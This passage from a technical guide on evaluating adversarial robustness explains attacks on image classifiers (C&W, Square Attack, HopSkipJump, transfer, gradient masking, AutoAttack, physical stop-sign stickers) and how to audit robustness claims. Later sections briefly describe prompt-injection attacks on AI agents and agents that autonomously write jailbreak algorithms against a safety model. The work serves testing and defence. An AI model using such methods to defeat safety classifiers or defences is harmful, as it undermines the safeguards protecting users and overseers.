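$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the last layer turns the scores into probabilities. While another class leads, $f$ is the size of its lead over the target class. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ drops to zero once the target class catches up with the leading class, and the search then only minimizes the change to the input. With a larger $\kappa$, the target class must lead by a margin, which requires a larger change but makes the network more confident in its mistake.

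The constant $c$ sets the weight on reaching the target class relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the search leaves the image almost unchanged and never reaches the target class, and if it is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimization, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success, to find the smallest value that works.

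Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each value of the altered image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ and searched over $w$. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every $w$ gives a valid image, and the search does not get stuck at the limits as it can when values are cut off there.

They chose the function $f$ by comparing seven candidates. The best produced changes about a third as large as the worst, the loss used in earlier attacks. In this comparison they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image, with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient calculations in all, though 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result. They described their L2 and L-infinity attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

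Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a randomly chosen target class on every CIFAR-10 image, with an average L2 change of 0.33. That is less than a fifth of the L2 distance that the common L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. Their L-infinity version could make an ImageNet network output any chosen class by changing each pixel value by a single brightness step. Image files store only whole brightness steps, and rounding to them can undo changes this small, so Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Any test of a system that reads ordinary image files should do the same.

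Finding the smallest change is most useful when nobody knows which budget is realistic. One run gives a distance for each input, and the tester can sort these distances to find the accuracy at every budget. If the threat model fixes a single budget, PGD usually gives the accuracy at that budget with less computation.

### Attacks through scores

Many services return a score or probability for each class but reveal nothing else about the model. An attacker can then change the input, see whether the correct class's score drops relative to the others, and keep the changes that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an efficient search that uses no gradients. It starts by covering the image with faint vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by the full perturbation budget. The attack then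 picks a random square in the image, sets the perturbation inside it to plus or minus the budget for each colour channel, and submits the result. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares become smaller as the search goes on.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps, and at most 10,000 queries per picture. Against ResNet-50, a widely used image network, it succeeded on every picture that the network had classified correctly. The median was 11 queries and the average 73, because a few hard pictures took many more. Against a second network, Inception v3, the median was 24 and the average 197, and 0.3% of attempts failed. Bandits, an earlier score-based attack, needed an average of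 727 queries on ResNet-50 and 957 on Inception v3. On a third network, VGG-16, the Square Attack's median was a single query, so the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures it fooled.

These networks had no defence, and the budget was fairly large. With an L2 budget of 5, the averages rose to 616 queries for ResNet-50 and 1,100 for Inception v3. Networks built to resist attacks take far more effort to fool. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack used up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries for a single digit. This reduced accuracy to 88.25%, almost as low as with the best white-box attack. On a second robust network, it beat the best white-box result. A tester with full access to a network therefore has good reason to run a random search in addition to white-box attacks.

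### Attacks through labels alone

If the service returns only the winning class, small changes to most inputs produce no visible effect. The attacker can learn something only at the decision boundary, the set of points where the answer switches from one class to another. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed for this case, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it closer to the original. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the main steps:

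1. Add random noise to the original image until the label changes. The result is usually far too distorted to be useful.
2. Search between the noisy image and the original by repeated halving, keeping the half in which the label changes, until the current image sits just beyond the boundary.
3. Make many tiny random changes to that image and record which ones leave the wrong label in place. Averaging the changes that do, and subtracting those that don't, gives an estimate of the direction that leads away from the correct class.
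4. Take a step in that direction, then halve the distance to the original again to find a closer point on the boundary.

The last three steps repeat until the image is close enough to the original or the queries run out. Each query in the third step yields only one bit of information, and an image has thousands of values, so the estimate takes many queries. HopSkipJump needed significantly fewer than several earlier label-only attacks, according to Chen and colleagues, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries are not unusual. A company that hides its model's scores forces an attacker to make more queries, but the adversarial examples still exist.

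### Transfer from a surrogate model

For a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a surrogate, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits only the resulting image to the real system. How well this works depends heavily on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 50.0% with the network's own gradients, to 64.2% with gradients from an independently trained copy that had also learned from adversarial examples, and only to 86.0% with gradients from a copy trained on unmodified images alone. A tester who used only that last copy as a surrogate would have thought the network almost immune to transfer attacks.

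Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, and these caused a 19.6% error rate in a network trained to resist such examples. Examples built on the resistant network caused a 40.9% error rate in the ordinary one.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends using a surrogate as similar as possible to the real model, trained on the same data if the tester has it. It also recommends attacking several surrogates at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another network. The adversarial examples should make the surrogate err with high confidence, because an image that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may fall on the correct side of the real model's boundary. Raising the margin $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack increases this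 confidence. In the MNIST tests by Mądry and colleagues, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 50 lowered the attacked network's accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.4%.

### What a limit on queries can prevent

A limit on queries is most useful against label-only attacks, which may need thousands of queries for one image. It protects much less if the service returns scores. Some respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues allowed fewer than 100 queries, but the Square Attack's median query counts were only 11 and 24. A limit of 100 would have stopped the attack on the hardest pictures but not on most pictures. These medians come from undefended networks that accepted exact pixel values, so an attack through a camera or on a stronger model would take longer.

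A query limit does nothing against the search stage of a transfer attack, which runs entirely on the attacker's own computer, though it can reduce the number of finished images the attacker gets to try. A limit also fails when the attacker can buy the product and practise at home, as with the voice assistant and the driver-assistance camera, or can spread the queries over many accounts. Testers should therefore count a query limit as protection only if the system enforces it on everyone who could run the attack. They should also report accuracy without the limit, to show what would happen if an attacker got around it.

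### Choosing the budget

The budget should come from the threat model, but it also has an upper limit. A large enough change can destroy the picture's content, and then a wrong answer no longer shows a weakness. People can often still read MNIST digits when every pixel may change by 0.3, since the digits are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.2 makes most pictures unrecognizable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Before fixing a budget, the tester should look at a few dozen inputs altered by that amount and check whether the original labels still apply.

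The choice of test budget can greatly change the result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks to recognize pictures of clothing, one with adversarial examples at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. At a test budget of 0.1, their robust accuracies were similar, at 73.0% and 75.3%. At 0.2, the first network fell to 8.35% and the second to 68.2%. Testing only at 0.1 would not have revealed this gap. The experiment used one small design and one dataset, so other networks may decline more gradually, but a developer who trains and tests at the same budget could miss a similar drop.

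A curve of accuracy against budget avoids the problem. A minimum-change attack produces the whole curve in one run. With PGD, the tester can use binary search to look for the smallest budget that succeeds on each input. These budgets apply only when the attacker can set the numbers the model receives. For altered road signs, the tester instead limits the size and location of the alteration and searches for one that works across many viewing conditions.

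### Choosing the steps and restarts

Together, the steps have to be long enough to cross the allowed range. A pixel that starts at one edge of an L-infinity budget of 0.3 has to travel 0.6 to reach the other edge. Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 on MNIST, so 40 steps could cover only 0.4, while 100 steps could cover the full range. This may be one reason the longer attack did better. Durgule set the step size to a quarter of the budget and took 20 steps, enough to cross the range more than twice. Steps that are too large jump over narrow peaks in the loss. The best size depends on the model, so testers should try several, as *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) did for its network.

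According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, white-box attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually need 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255. The guide suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more failures. If it does, the search was too short. The guide also reports that at least 10 random starting points have worked well. Testers should try doubling that number too, because Mosbach's test shows that a search can stop improving with more steps and still improve with more starting points.

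Testers can save much of the computation by running a fast attack first. Once any attack has caused an error within the perturbation budget, that input counts as a failure and needs no further testing. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method left 56.1% of the images correctly classified, so only those images would have needed longer attacks.

### Calculating robust accuracy

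Suppose that a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the kind of data the system will meet, and runs a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ on each of them. The robust accuracy is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{the model classifies } a(x_i) \text{ correctly}\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if the model withstands every attack. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 inputs survive PGD and 680 survive the Square Attack, but only 600 survive both. The robust accuracy is then 60%, and reporting the stronger attack's result of 68% would overstate it. The same rule applies to the steps and restarts of a single attack. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* counted an input as robust only if the attack failed at every step of every restart.

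Inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack also count as failures. If the model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly and the attacks then break 300 of those, robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% (300 out of 900) if the tester counts only inputs the model first classified correctly, and 40% (400 out of 1,000) if every wrong answer counts as a success. Researchers use both definitions, so a report should give the numbers behind the percentage.

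The result also depends on which inputs happened to be in the sample. The standard error of a proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0155$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 3 percentage points here, so the robust accuracy against these attacks is probably between 57% and 63%. With 100 inputs the margin would be nearly 10 points, and with 10,000 about 1 point. A difference of 2 points between two models tested on separate samples of 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust. Testing both models on the same inputs gives a more precise comparison, because the tester can look at the inputs on which they differ.

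A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter most. If stop signs make up 2% of 1,000 road-sign pictures, the tester has only 20 of them, and a result of 60% on those has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The tester can solve this by drawing a separate, larger sample of stop signs. Even if none of 1,000 inputs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

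The margin of error covers only sampling error, and adding more inputs does not make up for a weak attack. With a fixed amount of computing time, a tester usually learns more from running a thorough attack on 1,000 inputs than a hasty one on 10,000.

### The same attack in different software

Most testers download attacks from public libraries instead of writing their own. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of library matters in *AttackBench*. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, from six libraries and from the original researchers' code, and ran them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. The benchmark counted the passes itself and kept the smallest successful change each attack found, even if the attack's own code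 would have returned a worse one.

To compare the attacks at every budget at once, the researchers drew each attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget. A better attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves less area beneath it. They then built a best-case curve by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. The score of an attack on one model, its optimality, is

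$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy without any attack, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-case curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-case curve up to that budget. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and an attack that finds nothing within $\epsilon_0$ scores zero. Averaging over the models gives an overall score.

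The largest gaps were between implementations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, with the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all changes), the original code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. By default, ART started each search from five random points and the original from one, so the ART version used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. Part of this gap therefore comes from the benchmark's limit on passes and might shrink with more computing time. Checking only whether the attack fooled the models would not have revealed the problem, because the ART version still did so on 98.8% of images when the size of the change was unlimited. Its changes were much larger than necessary.

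An attack's original code sometimes performs worse than a later version. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% with the L2 norm and 39.1% with the L-infinity norm, while the AdvLib library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%, probably because the two versions used different loss functions by default. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A poor default setting is harder to notice than a crash because it produces a plausible but inflated robust accuracy. The scores do not translate directly into percentage points of robust accuracy, so they cannot be used to calculate how far off any particular published result is.

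In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise practitioners to examine an attack's code before trusting its results. The settings most worth checking are the loss function, the step size, the number of restarts and whether the code returns the best result or the last one. A test report should list these settings, the library and its version so that others can repeat the test. Since no attack in the benchmark scored 100%, it is also safer to run several and keep the worst result for the model on each input. AutoAttack, a widely used package that includes the Square Attack, automates this.

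## Checking that a good result is not the product of a weak attack

A robust accuracy of 60% can mean that 60% of the inputs have no adversarial example within the budget, or that the attack was too weak to find the ones they have. Write $f(x)$ for the model's answer, $y$ for the correct one, and $D$ for the set of perturbations that the attacks actually tried. Because $D$ is only a tiny part of the allowed range,

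$$\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y] \;\leq\; \min_{\delta \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x+\delta)=y]$$

The left-hand side is 1 only if the model withstands every allowed perturbation of $x$, while the right-hand side is the test result for $x$. When both are averaged over all inputs, the measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For many published defences, the true figure turned out to be close to zero.

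### How gradient masking hides failures

The usual reason for a large gap is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial examples still exist. This can happen with the linear classifier that has 1,000 inputs, weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a score of 0.6 for a stop sign and a budget of 0.01. Its developer might add a step that rounds every input value to the nearest multiple of 0.02 and leaves the picture's score at 0.6. Rounding then almost always removes a very small change to a value, so the gradient is exactly zero. PGD gets no direction from it and stays at its random starting point, and the test counts the picture as robust.

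An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient, then move each value by 0.01 in the harmful direction, as before. If the values are spread evenly, about half of them cross a rounding threshold and change by the full 0.02, and the rest do not change. The score drops by about 500 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.0, the same as without the defence, and ends near −0.4. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the real model in the forward pass and replaces the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation only in the backward pass.

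Extreme confidence can mask gradients too. Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 10, 8 and 5, and its developer multiplies all scores by 100. This doesn't change the order of the classes for any input, so every adversarial example still works. But the leading class is now ahead by 200, and the runner-up's probability is about $e^{-200}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed loss and its gradient become zero as well.

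Some defences add random noise to the input, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Averaging over 20 draws shrinks the random part by a factor of about 4.5. Adaptive attacks, which testers design against a particular defence, often use EOT and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

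### Warning signs in the results

Gradient masking often produces results that would be impossible if the attacks were working properly. The easiest to spot is a one-step attack that fools the model on more images than an iterative one. Suppose the model still classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 700 under PGD with the same budget. The one-step attack has fooled the model on at least 100 images where PGD failed. PGD should have succeeded on most of them, since it has many chances to improve on a single step. When it doesn't, the loss near the original image is probably so jagged that small steps get stuck on a minor peak, while one large step jumps past it.

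Black-box attacks work with less information than white-box attacks, so they should not beat them by much. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found this sign of a weak attack in networks trained with TRADES, a method that researchers widely trust. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, and it rewards the network for giving similar outputs on an image and its attacked version. One network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, had an accuracy of 28.7% against ten steps of PGD, a white-box attack, but only 12.2% against the Square Attack, a black-box one. A second network, trained with the same settings and a different random seed, had accuracies of 24.4% and 24.3%. A developer who compared the two networks with PGD alone would have picked the first,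 which was also slightly more accurate on unaltered pictures.

At those settings, 7 out of 10 training runs showed a gap of at least 8 points between the two attacks. When the developers gave robustness a lower weight in the loss, all 10 runs showed such a gap, and with a higher weight at most one in 10 did. Masking can therefore arise by accident in a method that usually works, and a result from one training run may not hold for the next.

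A very large budget should bring accuracy down to the level of guessing or below. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same grey rectangle. With ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 10%, so a measured 35% would prove that the attack had missed failures. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) ran this check on two defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. At a budget of 128/255, just over 0.5, the defended agents still made the right decision 30% and 35% of the time. Unless always giving the same answer would be right about that often, the attack missed failures. The check used only ten pages, but a second check, on 20 pages, supports this conclusion for one of the defences. Running the attack for longer, with an extra restart, lowered that defence's accuracy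 by 15 points, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 30.

Li and colleagues also used a more direct measure of whether a search has finished, the first-order stationary condition:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in S}\; \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

Here $x^k$ is the point where the attack stopped and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The formula estimates how much further the loss could rise if the search moved from $x^k$ to the best point in $S$. A value near zero suggests that the attack reached a peak. In the masked TRADES runs, the value rose sharply. FOSC would not detect the rounding defence, though, because a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero. Other measurements of the search can also be misleading. Durgule found that the loss and the gradient directions followed similar paths during PGD in networks with very different robust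 accuracies.

### The re-evaluations that set the standard

Carlini and Wagner broke ten methods of detecting adversarial examples in 2017. The next year, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The 2019 guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned these lessons into a checklist for designers, which includes looking for the warning signs above and running an adaptive attack on every new defence.

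By 2020 many designers were trying to follow this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which came with some form of adaptive test, and broke all thirteen. This shows that designers who attack their own work often stop too early. It does not show that every defence of the time would have failed, because the thirteen were chosen for their teaching value. In the same year Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

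Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network under a twenty-step PGD attack, and a network trained by their method scores 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack. Four other published defences there score between 0% and 1.35%.

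### What AutoAttack does and what it misses

AutoAttack has no settings that need adjusting for each model, so a designer cannot weaken it by choosing a poor step size. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is APGD with the ordinary loss. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example with scores of 10, 8 and 5, that ratio is 2/5, and it stays 2/5 after the developer multiplies everything by 100. The gradient therefore survives.
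- FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point, steps to the closest place on it, and keeps pulling the result back towards the original image.
- The Square Attack is the random search that uses only the model's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

On the masked TRADES network, the attacks on their own left accuracies of 19.2%, 18.9%, 19.2% and 12.2%, and together they left 10.4%.

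The weakness of any fixed set is that designers know it in advance. A defence can stop all four attacks without being robust, and its designer may not notice. MeanSparse is a recent example. It takes a network that already has adversarial training and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which flattens the network's response to small changes. RobustBench lists three networks with this addition, and outside researchers' adaptive results appear beside AutoAttack's. The figures are from April 2026, for an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

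| Original network | AutoAttack, original | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adaptive attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Fourth place, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| First place, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack alone shows a gain of 1 to 2 points in each case. With BPDA in the two APGD attacks, the gain becomes a small loss, and the version that would have led the CIFAR-10 table drops to second place. The CIFAR-10 leader, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attack still causes errors on about a fifth of all pictures. For the CIFAR-100 leader, RobustBench reports a best known accuracy of 42.66% under attack, compared with 75.22% on unaltered pictures.

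Bigger gaps occur further down the list. A defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the test also included adversarial examples built on the network it had started from. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% with 30 restarts of the Square Attack and one of APGD-CE, so the standard attacks had stopped too soon.

RobustBench also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input, because AutoAttack's results on them are less reliable. A high place on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that an ordinary network is robust, but the excluded defences need a different test.

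### Inflated scores for diffusion purifiers

Diffusion purifiers, which use both randomness and many repeated steps, have been the hardest defences to test in recent years. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise a little at a time. The defence adds noise to the input to mask the attacker's perturbation, has the diffusion model clean the picture, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. A white-box attack has to calculate the gradient through every cleaning step, but storing all the intermediate results takes a huge amount of memory, so most early tests used approximations.

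A diffusion purifier called GDMP had a robust accuracy of 75.59% against BPDA, but *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reduced it to 24.06% by calculating gradients through the purifier itself. BPDA had worked well on the rounding defence because rounding hardly changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression also hardly change a picture, whereas diffusion purifiers change its structure even when there is no attack. An attacker who treats such a purifier as if it did nothing therefore gets a poor gradient.

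A model can pass every check for warning signs if all the attacks are weak in the same way. DiffPure, the best-known purifier, passed the black-box check. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports that it scored higher against the Square Attack than against AutoAttack, as a model without masking should. But the AutoAttack score came from a faulty gradient approximation, so both scores were too high and the comparison was uninformative. *ADBM* (2024) later measured scores of 42% to 49%, depending on how much noise the purifier added.

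Testing has improved since then. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes AutoAttack as likely to overestimate these defences and uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws and exact gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients practical by recalculating intermediate results as needed, so memory use no longer grows with the number of cleaning steps.

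Attackers may also change the kind of perturbation. In *TARO* (2026), two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an attack that alters broad, smooth patterns which purifiers have difficulty removing. DiffBreak keeps the picture close to the original by a measure of perceived similarity but is not bound by the usual 8/255 limit. The 42% to 49% for DiffPure applies only within that limit, so the two results do not contradict each other.

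### Shortcuts that save computing time

Strong attacks require a lot of computing, and recent papers often state where they reduced it. *TARO* used 64 images for its DiffBreak test and averaged the results over three trials. That is enough to show that a defence has collapsed, but a score near 50% on 64 images has a margin of error of about 12 points. *NADD* (2026), another purification paper, notes that full gradients take a lot of computing and describes a substitute that takes less by running the purifier with fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* had criticised an earlier attack of this kind for not calculating the full gradient.

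The number of training runs also matters. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained only one network per setting because of the compute required, using methods that included TRADES. They tested with AutoAttack, which would catch most masking of the kind Li and colleagues found. But with one run per setting, a reader cannot tell whether a small difference between two settings is real or due to the random seed.

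Evaluators may also be tempted to leave out an adaptive attack that achieves little. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates prompt injection attacks on AI agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of such instructions, but the automated attack regained success against four of them. A few months later *APEX* (2026), which proposes a new defence, omitted AutoDojo from its adaptive tests on one benchmark because AutoDojo had barely improved on the original attacks. *APEX* states that this result applies only to the attack and model it tried. An auditor should treat such a result as a reason to try another attack, since the first may have been poorly suited to the target.

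### How far AI agents can break defences unaided

Breaking a defence mostly means reading someone's code and writing an attack for it, which AI agents can increasingly do. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 75 defences to measure how well agents do this. 51 came from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, whose makers rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

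The agent works in four steps. It runs the defence on an image, makes the calculation differentiable so that gradients can pass through it, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends it to an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Other failures came from gradient masking. In one case the agent replaced a step that blocked the gradient with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence, which gave the attack no useful direction.

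In the final version of the benchmark paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the course versions, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much better at programming, so current ones would probably do better.

Most of the evidence from 2026 involves attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent repeatedly wrote, tested and improved attack algorithms with no human involved, and its algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones. Against one safety model, they succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests not used during development, compared with at most 50% for the existing algorithms. The agent had full access to the models it attacked, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on defended image classifiers.

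The main change for testers is cost. An attempt in the 2025 experiments cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a designer can afford to run an automated adaptive attack before publishing or releasing a defence. However, a failed attempt is weak evidence of robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks reduced the defences' average accuracy from 85.8% to 63.5%, and much of the remaining accuracy reflected code the agent could not get to work.

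Attackers gain most where the defence and the model are public, because they can give an agent the same material it gets in the benchmark. Against a closed product, they still need a surrogate model or many queries. A company that builds on open-source models should therefore assume that even a non-expert can run an adaptive attack.

### Auditing someone else's claim

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, offers a useful case to practise on, because the paper is frank about its shortcuts. Wang adds a new final stage to the network that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, and reports that robust accuracy rises from 74.1% to 76.4%. The new stage assigns a picture to the class whose typical example is closest, and it calculates these typical examples partly from the other pictures processed in the same batch. An audit could go as follows:

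1. Write down exactly what the claim covers: the data, norm, budget, number of images, attacks and settings. Wang used a quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps where AutoAttack uses 100, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks. By Wang's own estimate this raises scores by about 0.5 points, so the 76.4% is comparable with the 74.1% but not with figures on the leaderboard.
2. Run the same attack code on an undefended network. Accuracy should fall to about zero, and if it does not, the code is faulty.
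3. Check for the warning signs. Compare one step with many and white-box with black-box attacks, raise the budget to 0.5, and double the steps and restarts.
4. Read the defence's code and list every part that could flatten, block or randomise the gradient. Wang names two, an abrupt choice between classes and the sudden jumps this causes in the typical examples.
5. Attack each of those parts. Wang built adversarial examples on a smoothed version of the defence and on the original network, then tried them on the full defence, and also ran the Square Attack. An auditor should add tests that vary the other pictures in the batch, since an attacker might control them or submit a picture alone.
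6. Repeat the test with more images, fresh random draws and several trained copies. With 2,500 images the margin of error on each score is about 1.7 points, so the auditor should also count the images on which the two networks differ.
7. Calculate the share of images that survived every attack. Wang defines the final score as the lowest accuracy across the attacks, which could be higher. Report the lower figure as an upper bound, together with every shortcut that remains.

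## Testing vehicle cameras with altered signs and projected images

PGD and the Square Attack directly change the numbers a model receives as input. An attacker at the roadside can't do that and has to change something the camera will photograph, such as a sign, a poster or a patch of light on the road. The change must still work after printing and at different distances, viewing angles and weather conditions, and the car's software may look at dozens of frames before it acts. Testers have to check both whether the altered object fools the vision model and whether it changes what the car does. For attacks that hide signs, these two results have been very different.

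### Making a change that survives the camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, identify four obstacles to fooling a classifier with an altered sign. The light and the camera's distance and angle from the sign change constantly. The attacker cannot control the scenery behind the sign. A change of one or two brightness steps, which can fool a model that reads image files, may be too faint for a camera to record. Printers can reproduce only some colours, and they reproduce those imperfectly.

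Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which testers also use against randomised defences, to deal with changing conditions. The attacker optimises the average result over many simulated photographs instead of the result on one:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

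Here $x$ is the original surface and $x'$ the altered one. $T$ is the range of conditions the attack should work under, and $t$ is one condition drawn from it, such as a certain distance, rotation and brightness. The first term rewards a high probability for the wrong class the attacker wants. The second penalises visible change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step, the algorithm draws a new batch of conditions, simulates a photograph under each, averages the gradients and adjusts the surface.

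Suppose that one sticker design produces the wrong class with probability 0.9 from close up, 0.1 from far away and 0.1 at dusk. A second design produces it with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in the same conditions. An attacker who optimised on a single close-up photograph would choose the first design. EOT would select the second, because it averages 0.57 over the three conditions and the first averages only 0.37. The logarithm in the formula favours the second design further, because it heavily penalises any condition in which the attack almost never works.

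The same method works for solid objects. When the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the simulated photograph is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the class "rifle" and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. The model also classified a baseball optimised for the class "espresso" as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

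A pattern that has to work under a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the surface. For example, a pattern that has to work despite rotation, movement and rescaling is more visible than one that only has to work despite a small rotation. A report on a physical test should therefore list the conditions, because they matter as much as the perturbation budget does in a digital test.

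### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues applied this kind of averaging to road signs. Simulated conditions can miss physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Their attack minimises

$$\lambda \,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

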